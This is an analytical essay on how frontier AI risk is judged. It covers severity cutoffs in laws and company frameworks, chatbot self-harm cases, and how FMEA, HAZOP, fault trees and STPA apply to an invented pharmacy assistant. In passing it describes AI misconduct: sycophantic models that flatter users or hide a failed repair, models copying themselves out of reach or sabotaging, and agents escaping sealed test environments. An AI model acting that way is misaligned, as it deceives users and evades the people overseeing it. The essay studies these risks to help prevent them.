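The hypothetical chatbot does well on this measure. Its risk of one death per ten million users is a tenth of the British "broadly acceptable" level. It is either equal to Starr's lower target or ten times above it, depending on which figure he meant. An engineer who looked only at average individual risk might see no need to change the chatbot.

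But some users' risk can be far higher than the average. Suppose all 100 deaths occur among a million users who were already seriously ill or isolated. Their risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the level that British regulators call unacceptable, while the other 999 million users face none. Koessler and colleagues mention a rule for this sort of case, which requires American oil and gas facilities to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are more vulnerable.

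A test of individual risk would also miss the attack. Ten expected deaths a year among eight billion people is an annual risk of only about one in a billion per person, so catching the attack takes a test of societal risk.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed such a test in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under this test, the risk is intolerable if a single major industrial activity has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people. The invented attack is five times as likely as that limit and kills 200 times as many people.

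Safety engineering has a precedent for a cutoff at 50 deaths in one event, but that cutoff comes with a maximum probability, and a separate test covers people who die one at a time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the number of deaths but include neither a maximum probability nor a separate test for individual deaths.

In Britain, a company that passes such tests must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle), a standard that goes back to a 1949 English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The company may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so it must still take one that costs slightly more than it is worth.

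Suppose the chatbot company could prevent 60 of the 100 deaths by spending $60 million a year on better handling of conversations with people in crisis. The company would have to do it, because $1 million per death prevented is well below what governments in rich countries usually spend. It could reasonably refuse a further measure that cost $2 billion and prevented one more death. The calculation is the same whether people die together or separately, and it includes harms of any size.

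Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP also helps with the problem of infinite severity, since a company can stop when further precautions become grossly disproportionate. This seems to work only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe, because no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

### Who may choose the figure

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object to companies choosing these numbers at all. Specialists can estimate how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, but whether the benefits justify it depends on what a society values. In Starr's view, a technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate, and in nuclear power elected representatives and regulators had a large part in setting the limits. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, with no agreed limits for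 AI, the industry and organisations close to it have supplied their own, based on speculative existential dangers and a supposed arms race with China.

They also argue that a preference for societal over individual risk is typical of autocratic governments, which care more about the survival of the regime than about particular people. This is less convincing as a criticism of severity cutoffs, because their paper is mainly about military AI and Starr's own account has democracies using both scales. Britain is a democracy and has limits on mass-casualty accidents. The stronger criticism is that the developers' frameworks use only one scale, which the companies chose themselves.

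Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), are friendlier to the frameworks, but they also call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. They still want companies to begin now. Under their proposal, a company would first state the risk it is willing to accept and use that to set its capability thresholds. It would then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. Stating the limit first should make it harder to rationalise a risk afterwards, though they warn that it may also tempt companies to produce low estimates.

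The developers' best answer is that a severity cutoff has a narrower purpose than Khlaaf and Myers West suppose. On this account, it determines where to put tripwires, not how many deaths society should accept. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses "tripwire" for a capability that triggers a promise to add strong safeguards or else stop. Such a promise is burdensome to keep, so it makes sense only for a capability that could do enormous damage.

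Company frameworks also gave legislators a first version to improve on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act (which defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths). California and New York then chose a cutoff far below OpenAI's, so legislators did not simply adopt the companies' figures.

That weakens the objection but does not remove it. California and New York have decided how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Their definitions refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" but set no maximum probability, so the developer must judge how likely 50 deaths can be before a release becomes unacceptable.

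A lower cutoff can also come with weaker promises. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 newsletter, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The compliance framework may therefore constrain Anthropic less, despite its wider scope.

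### Whether a small fault is a hazard

Feakins and colleagues at York raise a different problem, using the example of *goal misspecification*, where training gives a model a goal that differs from the one its developers intended. Safety researchers already recognise this as a hazard. If it appears in some uses of a model and not in others, the researchers ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars of damage, or only when someone can foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask who decides.

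Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper helped bring safety cases into AI, focus on catastrophe, which they define as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues note that such definitions leave out the psychological harm that misaligned models could do through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Safety engineers have traditionally looked at physical and environmental harm, but they increasingly include some psychological harm too.

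The damage a fault does depends on where the model is used. Suppose developers wanted a model to be accurate, but training rewarded answers that people like, and the model learned to give pleasing answers instead. A homework helper with this fault gives undeserved praise. A medical assistant might falsely reassure someone about a lump, and an agent that maintains a power company's software might hide a failed repair.

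None of the definitions of "hazard" from safety engineering includes a minimum level of damage. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but nuclear engineers still treated it as a disaster. A severity cutoff can reasonably determine how much effort a hazard gets. If it also determines which hazards are listed, the people looking for faults will discard the mild cases, which usually appear first.

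Developers can reply that effort is limited. The best available figure for what a safeguard requires comes from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing involved. Five safeguards that each added this much would double the computing, so a company could not add one for every conceivable harm. Most safeguards against smaller harms probably require much less, though, and ALARP already lets a company refuse the ones that are not worth the money.

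The same episode supports the York researchers. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in killed no one and cost far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition, so it was minor by the company's own cutoff. Yet it helped bring about some of the most expensive precautions OpenAI has taken, because it revealed a weakness that could allow far more damage next time.

Irreversibility is a better reason to put catastrophes first. A company that discovers a harm to individual users can change the model and protect the rest, even though it cannot help those already hurt. Once a pandemic begins, or a model copies itself beyond anyone's reach, a correction may come too late for everyone. Anthropic includes irreversibility in one of its thresholds, which concerns AI systems whose sabotage could "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe,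 though the sabotage itself might kill no one.

This argument depends on the company noticing the smaller harms and acting on them. Someone has to be counting.

### Chatbots, emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI says its other policies deal with lesser harms, and Anthropic likewise refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. Self-harm among people who confide in chatbots is a hard test of this answer, because it happens to one person at a time and usually nobody involved is trying to misuse the model.

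OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though the groups probably overlap.

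These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress without it, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. But the figures show how easily serious harm could go unnoticed. If the first group were the same 1.2 million people all year, and ChatGPT caused the deaths of one in 12,000 of them, that would be the 100 deaths in the invented example. To detect that effect, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

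OpenAI's other safeguards had already failed once that year. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. It later said that its pre-release tests had included none specifically for sycophancy, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future launches.

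In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in a November court filing that he had broken its terms of use. Whatever the merits of the case, it is awkward to defend against a claim of harm by citing a policy that is supposed to cover that harm. A usage policy tells people what they may not do with a model, so it is better suited to preventing fraud than to protecting a teenager in a crisis, who needs the model to behave well.

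Rules for the model's own behaviour are closer to what is needed, and OpenAI has strengthened its own. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. A year later it revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists harm minimisation and care among the revised spec's five values, and reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The day after the revision, OpenAI announced a community safety report and new protections for teenagers. Anthropic also updated its usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, and clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health, as Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude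 AI?* reported.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers harms that SB 53 leaves out. New York also passed chatbot rules in 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

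The reply therefore holds up better in 2026 than it did in early 2025, when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and neither state's chatbot rules were in force. But most of these protections came after users had reported trouble or a family had sued. A company that had started from the ways people use a chatbot could have foreseen much of the trouble, because lonely people were bound to talk to a machine that answers kindly at any hour. Also, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's catastrophe framework gives a rate of user deaths at which the company would withdraw a model.

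## How FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees find hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and fault tree analysis are long-established methods of hazard analysis. In an FMEA, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. In a HAZOP, they ask how each flow between parts could depart from its purpose. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Researchers have begun to apply FMEA to software that uses language models, but some who considered all three methods for catastrophic risks from frontier AI rejected them.

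### An assistant for questions about prescriptions

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a telephone and chat assistant on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Patients ask the assistant when to take a medicine, whether they can drink alcohol with it, and what to do after missing a dose. The assistant can read their prescriptions but cannot change them. This example and its numbers are invented.

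| Part | What it does | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Turns a caller's speech into text (chat users skip this) | The question, to the model |
| Identity check | Matches the person to a patient by name and date of birth | The patient's number, to the record lookup |
| Record lookup | Fetches prescriptions from the chain's database | The prescription list, to the model |
| Leaflet search | Finds passages in the official medicine leaflets | The passages, to the model |
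| General-purpose model | Writes an answer | A draft, to the answer checker |
| Answer checker | Uses a second copy of the model to compare the draft with the prescription | Approved answers to the patient, blocked ones to the pharmacist |
| Pharmacist's queue | Holds the questions that the assistant could not answer | The pharmacist's reply, to the patient |

### FMEA and the risk priority number

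For an FMEA, the pharmacy's team needs this list of parts and the purpose of each. For every part, they write down the ways it could fail (its failure modes), along with each failure's possible causes, its effects, and the existing safeguards against it.

They then give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection measures how hard the failure is to catch in time, so 10 is the worst score. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

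risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first. Here are two failure modes each for the speech recogniser and the model:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | S | O | D | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Cannot make out the caller | Noisy line, unfamiliar accent | Caller gives up and misses a dose | 4 | 7 | 7 | 196 |
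| Speech recogniser | Hears the name of another medicine | Two names sound alike | Good advice about the wrong medicine | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Model | Says to take a weekly medicine every day | Most tablets are daily, and the model follows the usual pattern | Fatal overdose | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Model | Refuses a routine question | Training that made it cautious about medical advice | Patient waits for the pharmacist | 2 | 6 | 3 | 36 |

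A caller giving up has a severity of 4, because one missed dose usually does little harm. Callers give up every day, so occurrence is 7. Detection is also 7, because the call log records an abandoned call as a finished one. The product is 4 × 7 × 7 = 196.

The dosing error has a severity of 10 because people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Testers rarely saw the error, so occurrence is 2. The answer checker compares tablet counts well but often misses the dosing frequency, so detection is 7. The product is 10 × 2 × 7 = 140, which is lower than the score for abandoned calls, so the team would deal with abandoned calls first.

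The ranking is also fragile. A new assistant has no failure records, so the team had to guess whether to score the dosing error's occurrence at 2 or 3. A 3 would have raised the error's number to 210, the highest in the table.

Carmakers, who have used FMEA since the late 1960s, ran into the same trouble. Quality Digest compares a failure scored 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with another scored 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240. Inspectors catch nearly all the defects from the first failure, but one that escapes can kill a customer, while the second failure can only annoy people. Carmakers therefore required attention for any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the multiplied score. By 2009, a standard from the engineering body SAE International de-emphasized using a cutoff on that score as the main reason to act.

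In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which a team reads off a table. AIAG and VDA (2019) objected that the number weights its three factors equally and that many different combinations give the same product. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from a software supplier, says the table puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must recommend an improvement or record why the existing controls are acceptable. With severity first, the dosing error should move above the abandoned calls, although the team still has to guess how often it happens.

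Many medical teams still use the risk priority number, with adjustments. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, which covers the handling of trial drugs, selects every failure mode with the top severity score as well as those with the highest risk priority numbers. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, lists one study that treated numbers above 150 as high-risk and another that set the threshold at 212.5. The scoring scales also differ between studies, so the number means little outside the team that produced it.

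FMEA is systematic because every part has its own rows in the table. A reviewer can compare the table with the list of parts and see whether any part, such as the leaflet search, has no rows. But because FMEA takes one part at a time, analysts can easily miss harm from interactions between parts that are all working.

### FMEAs of language-model systems

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis similar to the prescription example. Eight experts used published research and brainstorming to identify 14 failure modes for a language model's summaries of patient records. They replaced the usual scales with five-point ones. Reviewers then applied the scheme to 36 hospital discharge summaries, which an open model had written from the real records of four patients in Geneva.

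After two rounds, the reviewers' agreement on which failure modes were present was moderate to substantial, and their agreement on severity and detectability was good. This is encouraging for a method that people often call guesswork. But the study covered only four patients and did not test whether the analysis prevents harm. It also concerned the text of the summaries, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a tired doctor relies on one.

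Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply what they call an AI-FMEA to a much wider range of systems. They sort failures into four levels: a technical component, the loop in which an AI agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct towards the people who authorised it, and the network of agents and its governance. For each failure mode they give typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. For example, an "unsafe action" may come from vague instructions or excessive permissions. An attempt to run a destructive command would reveal it, and the controls include a separate gate that the agent cannot switch off.

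These are generic rows for a team to adapt. Pan and colleagues do not score them, and they caution that accounts of incidents cannot give a failure rate without data on how much the systems were used. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) is another starting point. It lists fifteen failure modes, including calling the wrong tool and changes in behaviour after an update. Ready-made lists save time, but a team that only checks its system against them is not deriving hazards from the system itself.

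### HAZOP and the guide words

HAZOP is a standard method in chemical plants. A team of specialists from different fields divides the piping diagram into segments. For each segment, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and pressure to form deviations such as "no flow" and "more pressure". It then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it.

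The method also needs a design intent for each segment, which states what is supposed to happen there. For the flow from the record lookup to the model, the pharmacy's team could write: *before the model answers, it receives this patient's complete and current prescriptions, and nothing else.* They then apply the guide words.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
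| No | No record arrives | The database is down | The model gives a typical dose, which may be wrong for this patient |
| More | Old prescriptions arrive with the current ones | The lookup does not filter by date | The model quotes last year's dose |
| Less | Only the first ten medicines arrive | A limit on message length | The model misses a dangerous combination with the eleventh |
| Part of | Medicines arrive without dosing instructions | A field is blank | The model assumes that a weekly tablet is daily |
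| As well as | A doctor's private note arrives too | Notes share a field with instructions | The assistant reads the note to the patient |
| Reverse | Information goes from the model to the record | Someone later lets the assistant save "updates" | A patient's mistake becomes part of the record |
| Other than | Another patient's record arrives | Two patients share a name and a birthday | The patient follows someone else's prescription |
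| Late | Today's change has not arrived | The database copies changes overnight | The patient takes the old dose |

The last row describes an accident in which no part fails. A doctor halves a patient's dose at nine in the morning, and the patient calls at noon. The lookup fetches the latest record it has, which was copied overnight and still shows the old dose. The model reports that record accurately, and the checker confirms that the answer matches it. The overnight copying also works as designed. An FMEA team could easily miss this hazard, whereas a HAZOP team has to decide what "late" would mean here. Pan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

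A HAZOP therefore produces a table of deviations, which can include problems between parts that each work correctly. It is systematic because the team must apply every guide word to every flow, even when the combination seems implausible. For example, "reverse" seems implausible for a system that can only read records, but considering it can lead the team to ask whether the system will stay read-only.

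Guide words modify a stated intent, so they cannot be applied to a function that has none. The chain built the assistant to answer questions about medicines, but a widower who calls about his tablets may stay on the line to talk about his wife. The model can continue that conversation, but nobody has written down what it should do. The team can fix this by writing an intent, perhaps that the assistant should answer kindly and offer to connect him with a person. However, they first have to think of this case themselves, because the diagram does not show it.

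Published HAZOPs of systems that contain language models are hard to find. Researchers have more often used language models to do the analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37% of the scenarios that models produced were semantically valid, and the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. Models may be more useful as assistants to human experts. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had four models suggest failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool, because FMEA is time-consuming and depends heavily on the experts' experience.

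### Fault trees and bow-ties

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event and asks what would be enough to cause it. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them will do. Here is a small tree for the deadly dosing error, with probabilities for each question about a weekly medicine:

- The patient receives an instruction to take a weekly medicine daily. **AND**: both of these must happen.
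  - The model's draft says "daily". **OR**: either of these is enough.
    - The record arrives without dosing instructions and the model guesses wrongly: 3 in 10,000.
    - The record is complete but the model misreads it: 1 in 10,000.
  - The answer checker passes the draft: 1 in 50.

For rare causes under an OR gate, the analyst can simply add the probabilities, which gives 4 in 10,000 for a wrong draft. Under an AND gate the analyst multiplies, provided the causes are independent:

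4/10,000 × 1/50 = 8 in a million

If patients ask 500,000 such questions a year, about four patients will receive the deadly instruction. The tree also shows where to intervene. Every route to the accident requires the checker to miss a wrong draft, so a checker that missed only 1 in 500 would cut the total by 90%, while fixing the blank field in the records would cut it by only 75%.

The multiplication is the weak point because the checker is a copy of the model that wrote the draft, so whatever made the model treat a medicine as daily may make the checker do the same. If the checker passes half of the wrong drafts, the probability becomes 4/10,000 × 1/2, or 2 in 10,000, and a hundred patients a year receive the instruction. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying probabilities this way without evidence that the failures are independent, and cite experiments in which agents running the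 same model tended to fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a civil aviation rule that no single fault in an airliner may lead to a catastrophic failure. A blind spot about weekly medicines in the assistant's underlying model would break this rule, because it can make both the draft and the check fail. The assistant seems to meet the standard only because both must go wrong. A careful analyst would give the blind spot its own branch directly under the top event.

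To draw a fault tree, the team needs a defined event and a good understanding of how the system works, plus failure rates if they want to calculate probabilities. They break each event into causes that would be enough to produce it, and continue until they reach causes they can fix or whose likelihood they can estimate. The tree covers only the causes of the event at the top, so a tree for overdoses, however well drawn, will not show that the assistant might reveal a patient's HIV medicine to the wrong person.

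Bow-tie analysis also covers what happens after the unwanted event. The analyst puts the event in the middle of a diagram, its causes and the controls that should prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls that should limit the damage on the right. For the dosing error, a check for blank fields goes on the left and an urgent call from a pharmacist on the right.

### Adversaries and slow change

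Suppose a violent man knows his former wife's name and date of birth. He rings the assistant, passes the identity check and learns that she has started taking a medicine for pregnancy sickness, although no part of the system has failed. The HAZOP guide word "other than" could lead a team to consider a caller other than the patient, so these methods can identify malicious use, but the way they handle likelihood is poorly suited to it. An FMEA occurrence score assumes that a failure occurs at some rate, whereas an attacker looks for the failure, repeats it and may tell others how. He can also make two unlikely events in a fault tree happen together, for instance by wording a question so that the model and the checker both misread it.

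Slow change is even harder to find. Over two years, patients come to trust the assistant, fewer questions reach the pharmacist's queue, and the chain cuts the pharmacists' hours. A blocked answer that once waited ten minutes now waits until the next day. Nothing failed on any particular day, and the table from the launch still lists a prompt response from a pharmacist as a safeguard. The team might notice the change if they repeated the analysis every few months, especially if they measured the waiting time instead of copying it from the old table.

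In principle, the team could record most of these dangers in one of the formats. An AND gate in a fault tree can join events in which no part breaks, such as "the doctor changes the dose in the morning" and "the database updates overnight". But asking "how could this part fail?" does not lead people to these dangers, which is a serious limitation in a method meant to find hazards.

### Whether the methods suit frontier AI

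In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for use on catastrophic risks from AI. They left out FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees, which they considered traditional techniques for hardware reliability and thought might be too simple for catastrophes that involve complicated interactions between technical, economic and political events. Barrett and Baum had earlier proposed fault trees for such risks, but Koessler and Schuett replied that the trees reduce causes to straight chains of events that either happen or do not.

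They also thought the methods overlapped with others they preferred. One was the fishbone diagram, in which a group repeatedly asks why a problem might occur and sorts the causes into categories. They liked that it allows more freedom than HAZOP's fixed guide words. Another was bow-tie analysis, which they recommended to AI companies because it focuses on controls and is quick to learn. Their example was a model that copies itself during training, with barriers to the model's access on one side of the diagram and automatic detection of copies on the other.

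These preferences are open to question. The left half of a bow-tie is a fault tree, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that bow-ties also assume straight causal chains and often record what people already know. Fixed guide words restrict the analysis, but they also make a team consider deviations it would not have thought of.

Their rejection of the hardware techniques was conditional: they said companies should reconsider them if hardware became more critical. They gave three examples: safety mechanisms built into chips, AI systems that keep other dangerous AI systems in check, and AI in critical infrastructure. The second no longer looks hypothetical. Developers now monitor their own agents automatically, and a monitor that misses an alarm is a fairly traditional component failure.

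Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had a narrower problem. They wanted to analyse how a company could lose control of the coding agents it uses internally, and they set these methods aside for more specific reasons:

- Fault trees and bow-ties trace accidents to the failure of parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.
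- HAZOP assumes a process in well-defined segments with a clear design intent, and was not made for adversaries.
- FMEA lists the failures of individual parts, so it is less suited to risks that emerge from how the parts interact.

They chose STPA, which focuses on control, and two related methods. They rejected quantifying the risk because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, there is no accepted way to divide one into steps, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still too immature to supply the probabilities.

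These reasons are persuasive for a gradual loss of control, and most of the same problems appear on a small scale in the pharmacy example. But Carlucci and colleagues gave their reasons in advance and did not run the methods they rejected, so nobody knows what a HAZOP of the same company would have found. The argument is also weaker for the parts of a developer's operation that have a clear purpose.

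A sealed-off computer for testing dangerous models has a very clear design intent: no traffic reaches the outside world. The HAZOP guide word "more" prompts analysts to ask which connections could carry traffic out, and "late" prompts them to ask what an agent could do before anyone sees an alert. The AI-FMEA by Pan and colleagues has a row for this failure, which lists unintended network routes as a cause and automatic isolation as a control. They published it in September 2026, after agents had escaped from such tests, so the row does not prove that FMEA would have predicted the failure.

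Supporters of the older methods also have little evidence to cite. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that systematic hazard analysis can anticipate a wide range of harms from products that use machine learning, but concedes that, outside fields such as self-driving cars, most studies had only discussed the possibility. The Geneva study went beyond discussion, but a summary of a patient's record has an agreed purpose and an expert who can check it. Much of what people do with a general-purpose model has neither.

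## How STPA derives hazards from the way a system is controlled

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the premise that an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. She attributes such accidents to inadequate control, meaning that nobody has made sure the parts behave safely together. An STPA team starts from who or what gives the commands and how they learn the results, rather than from a list of parts as an FMEA team does.

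### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. But unfolding the legs also set the sensors off. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

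Another example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's movement triggered the device, so the rental cars would not start on arrival, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks came. The device had worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have prevented what the *STPA Primer* calls a component interaction accident.

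Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. The controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It chooses commands using a "process model", its picture of the current state of things, and may give a dangerous command when that picture is wrong.

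Google engineers describe such a case in an article for USENIX, a computing association. Google has a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a quota below what the service needed. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system never notified anyone that it was pending, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect. There was a fault upstream, where something had produced the wrong number, but the quota program responded to that number as designed. The engineers had worked hard on how the program adjusted quotas but understood less about where its information came from.

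### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The pharmacy chain's prescription assistant can show how the four steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook work. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Here are two:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or is injured because of how they took a medicine.
- **L-2:** Someone with no right to the information learns what medicines a patient takes.

The description of a loss should not include a cause, because wording such as "the model gives a fatal dose" would lead the team to focus on the model before they had looked at anything else.

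Next come the hazards, each a state of the whole service that can lead to one of these losses:

- **H-1:** The service leaves a patient with dosing instructions that differ from the current prescription (L-1).
- **H-2:** The service leaves a patient who needs urgent help without a pharmacist's attention (L-1).
- **H-3:** The service makes a patient's record available to someone else (L-2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a long list. A team can divide broad hazards into narrower ones later.

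The team then rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. H-2 becomes "the service must bring a patient who needs urgent help to a pharmacist's attention". Other constraints cover what should happen if prevention fails. For H-1, one might be "if a patient has received wrong instructions, the chain must find out and correct them before the next dose". The assistant has no way of doing this, so the team has found a gap before examining any of the system's parts.

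### Step 2: the control structure

The team now draws the controllers, usually with the most authority at the top. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | The pharmacy chain | Sets rules for advice to patients, orders changes | Incident reports, inspections |
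| Model supplier | The model inside the assistant | Releases and withdraws versions | Its own tests, customers' complaints |
| Pharmacy chain | The assistant and the pharmacists | Writes the assistant's instructions, suspends it, sets pharmacists' hours | The call log, the length of the queue |
| Pharmacist | How the patient takes the medicine | Answers questions, rings patients | Questions in the queue |
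| Assistant | How the patient takes the medicine | Gives advice, hands questions to the pharmacist | The patient's words, the prescription record |

The last row includes the speech recogniser, the answer checker and the other software parts. Analysts begin with broad units like this and split them when they need more detail. Calling something a controller does not imply that others obey it. For example, a patient can ignore both the assistant and the pharmacist.

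Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. The structure here has some flaws. The supplier can change every conversation the assistant has, but hears about this chain's patients only if the chain complains. The chain is closer to the patients but cannot alter the model. The pharmacists see only the questions in their queue, so they cannot notice a question that should have reached them but did not.

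### Step 3: unsafe control actions

For each command, the team looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action: a controller does not give the command, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The table covers two commands.

| Type | The assistant hands a question to the pharmacist | The chain suspends the assistant |
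|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The assistant does not hand over the question when the patient has already taken too much (H-2) | The chain does not suspend the assistant when it is giving out wrong doses (H-1) |
| Given | The assistant hands over the question, with a patient's record attached, when the caller is someone else (H-3) | The chain suspends the assistant when no pharmacist is on duty to take the calls (H-2) |
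| Wrong time or order | The assistant hands over the question after the pharmacist has gone home, when the patient needs an answer that night (H-2) | The chain suspends the assistant days after the first report of a wrong dose (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because handing over a question takes only a moment | The chain ends the suspension while the fault is still there (H-1), or continues it until the pharmacists cannot keep up (H-2) |

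The table shows that suspending the assistant, which is a safeguard, can also hurt people. An FMEA would probably have listed suspension as an existing control without examining how it could cause harm.

Every unsafe control action needs a context, because a command that was dangerous in all circumstances would not be in the design. The context must describe the actual conditions, such as "when the patient has already taken too much". "When the assistant wrongly treats the dose as normal" describes a possible cause, which belongs in the next step. The team records an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may not work.

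Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The types may cover every way to mishandle a command, but the table can still be incomplete, because each cell can hold any number of contexts and analysts have to think of them.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the team explains how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks down, its rules for choosing commands are inadequate, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model is wrong. Rules that were adequate at first can also become inadequate after something changes. For example, the team would have to explain why the assistant might not hand over a question from a patient who has taken too much.

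The chain's instructions tell the assistant to hand over any question it cannot answer from the prescription and the leaflets. During the trial, patients who had taken too much methotrexate always reached a pharmacist, because the model was cautious and handled overdoses as questions it could not answer. Since this happened every time, nobody wrote down that overdoses must go to a pharmacist.

The supplier then releases a new version that answers more questions itself, after customers complained about needless refusals. It also scores higher on the supplier's medical tests. A woman with arthritis writes that she took her methotrexate on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and asks when the next tablet is due. The assistant replies, correctly, that her prescription is for one dose a week, on Mondays. The answer checker compares this with the prescription and approves it. She decides to wait until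 Monday, but she has taken two extra doses and needs medical attention the day she writes.

Meanwhile, the pharmacists' queue gets shorter. The chain's managers still think overdoses go to a pharmacist, and they take the shorter queue as a good sign. The supplier's test results have improved too.

No component has failed in this scenario, and the model was following its instructions. An FMEA team could have listed "does not refer an overdose" as a failure mode of the model, but would have had to think of it unprompted. The STPA team finds it by asking what happens when the assistant does not give a particular command.

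The scenario leads to three requirements. The instructions must mention overdoses explicitly, the supplier must announce a new version early enough for the chain to rerun its own tests, and someone at the chain must read a sample of the conversations the assistant handled alone. Only the first requirement concerns the assistant itself.

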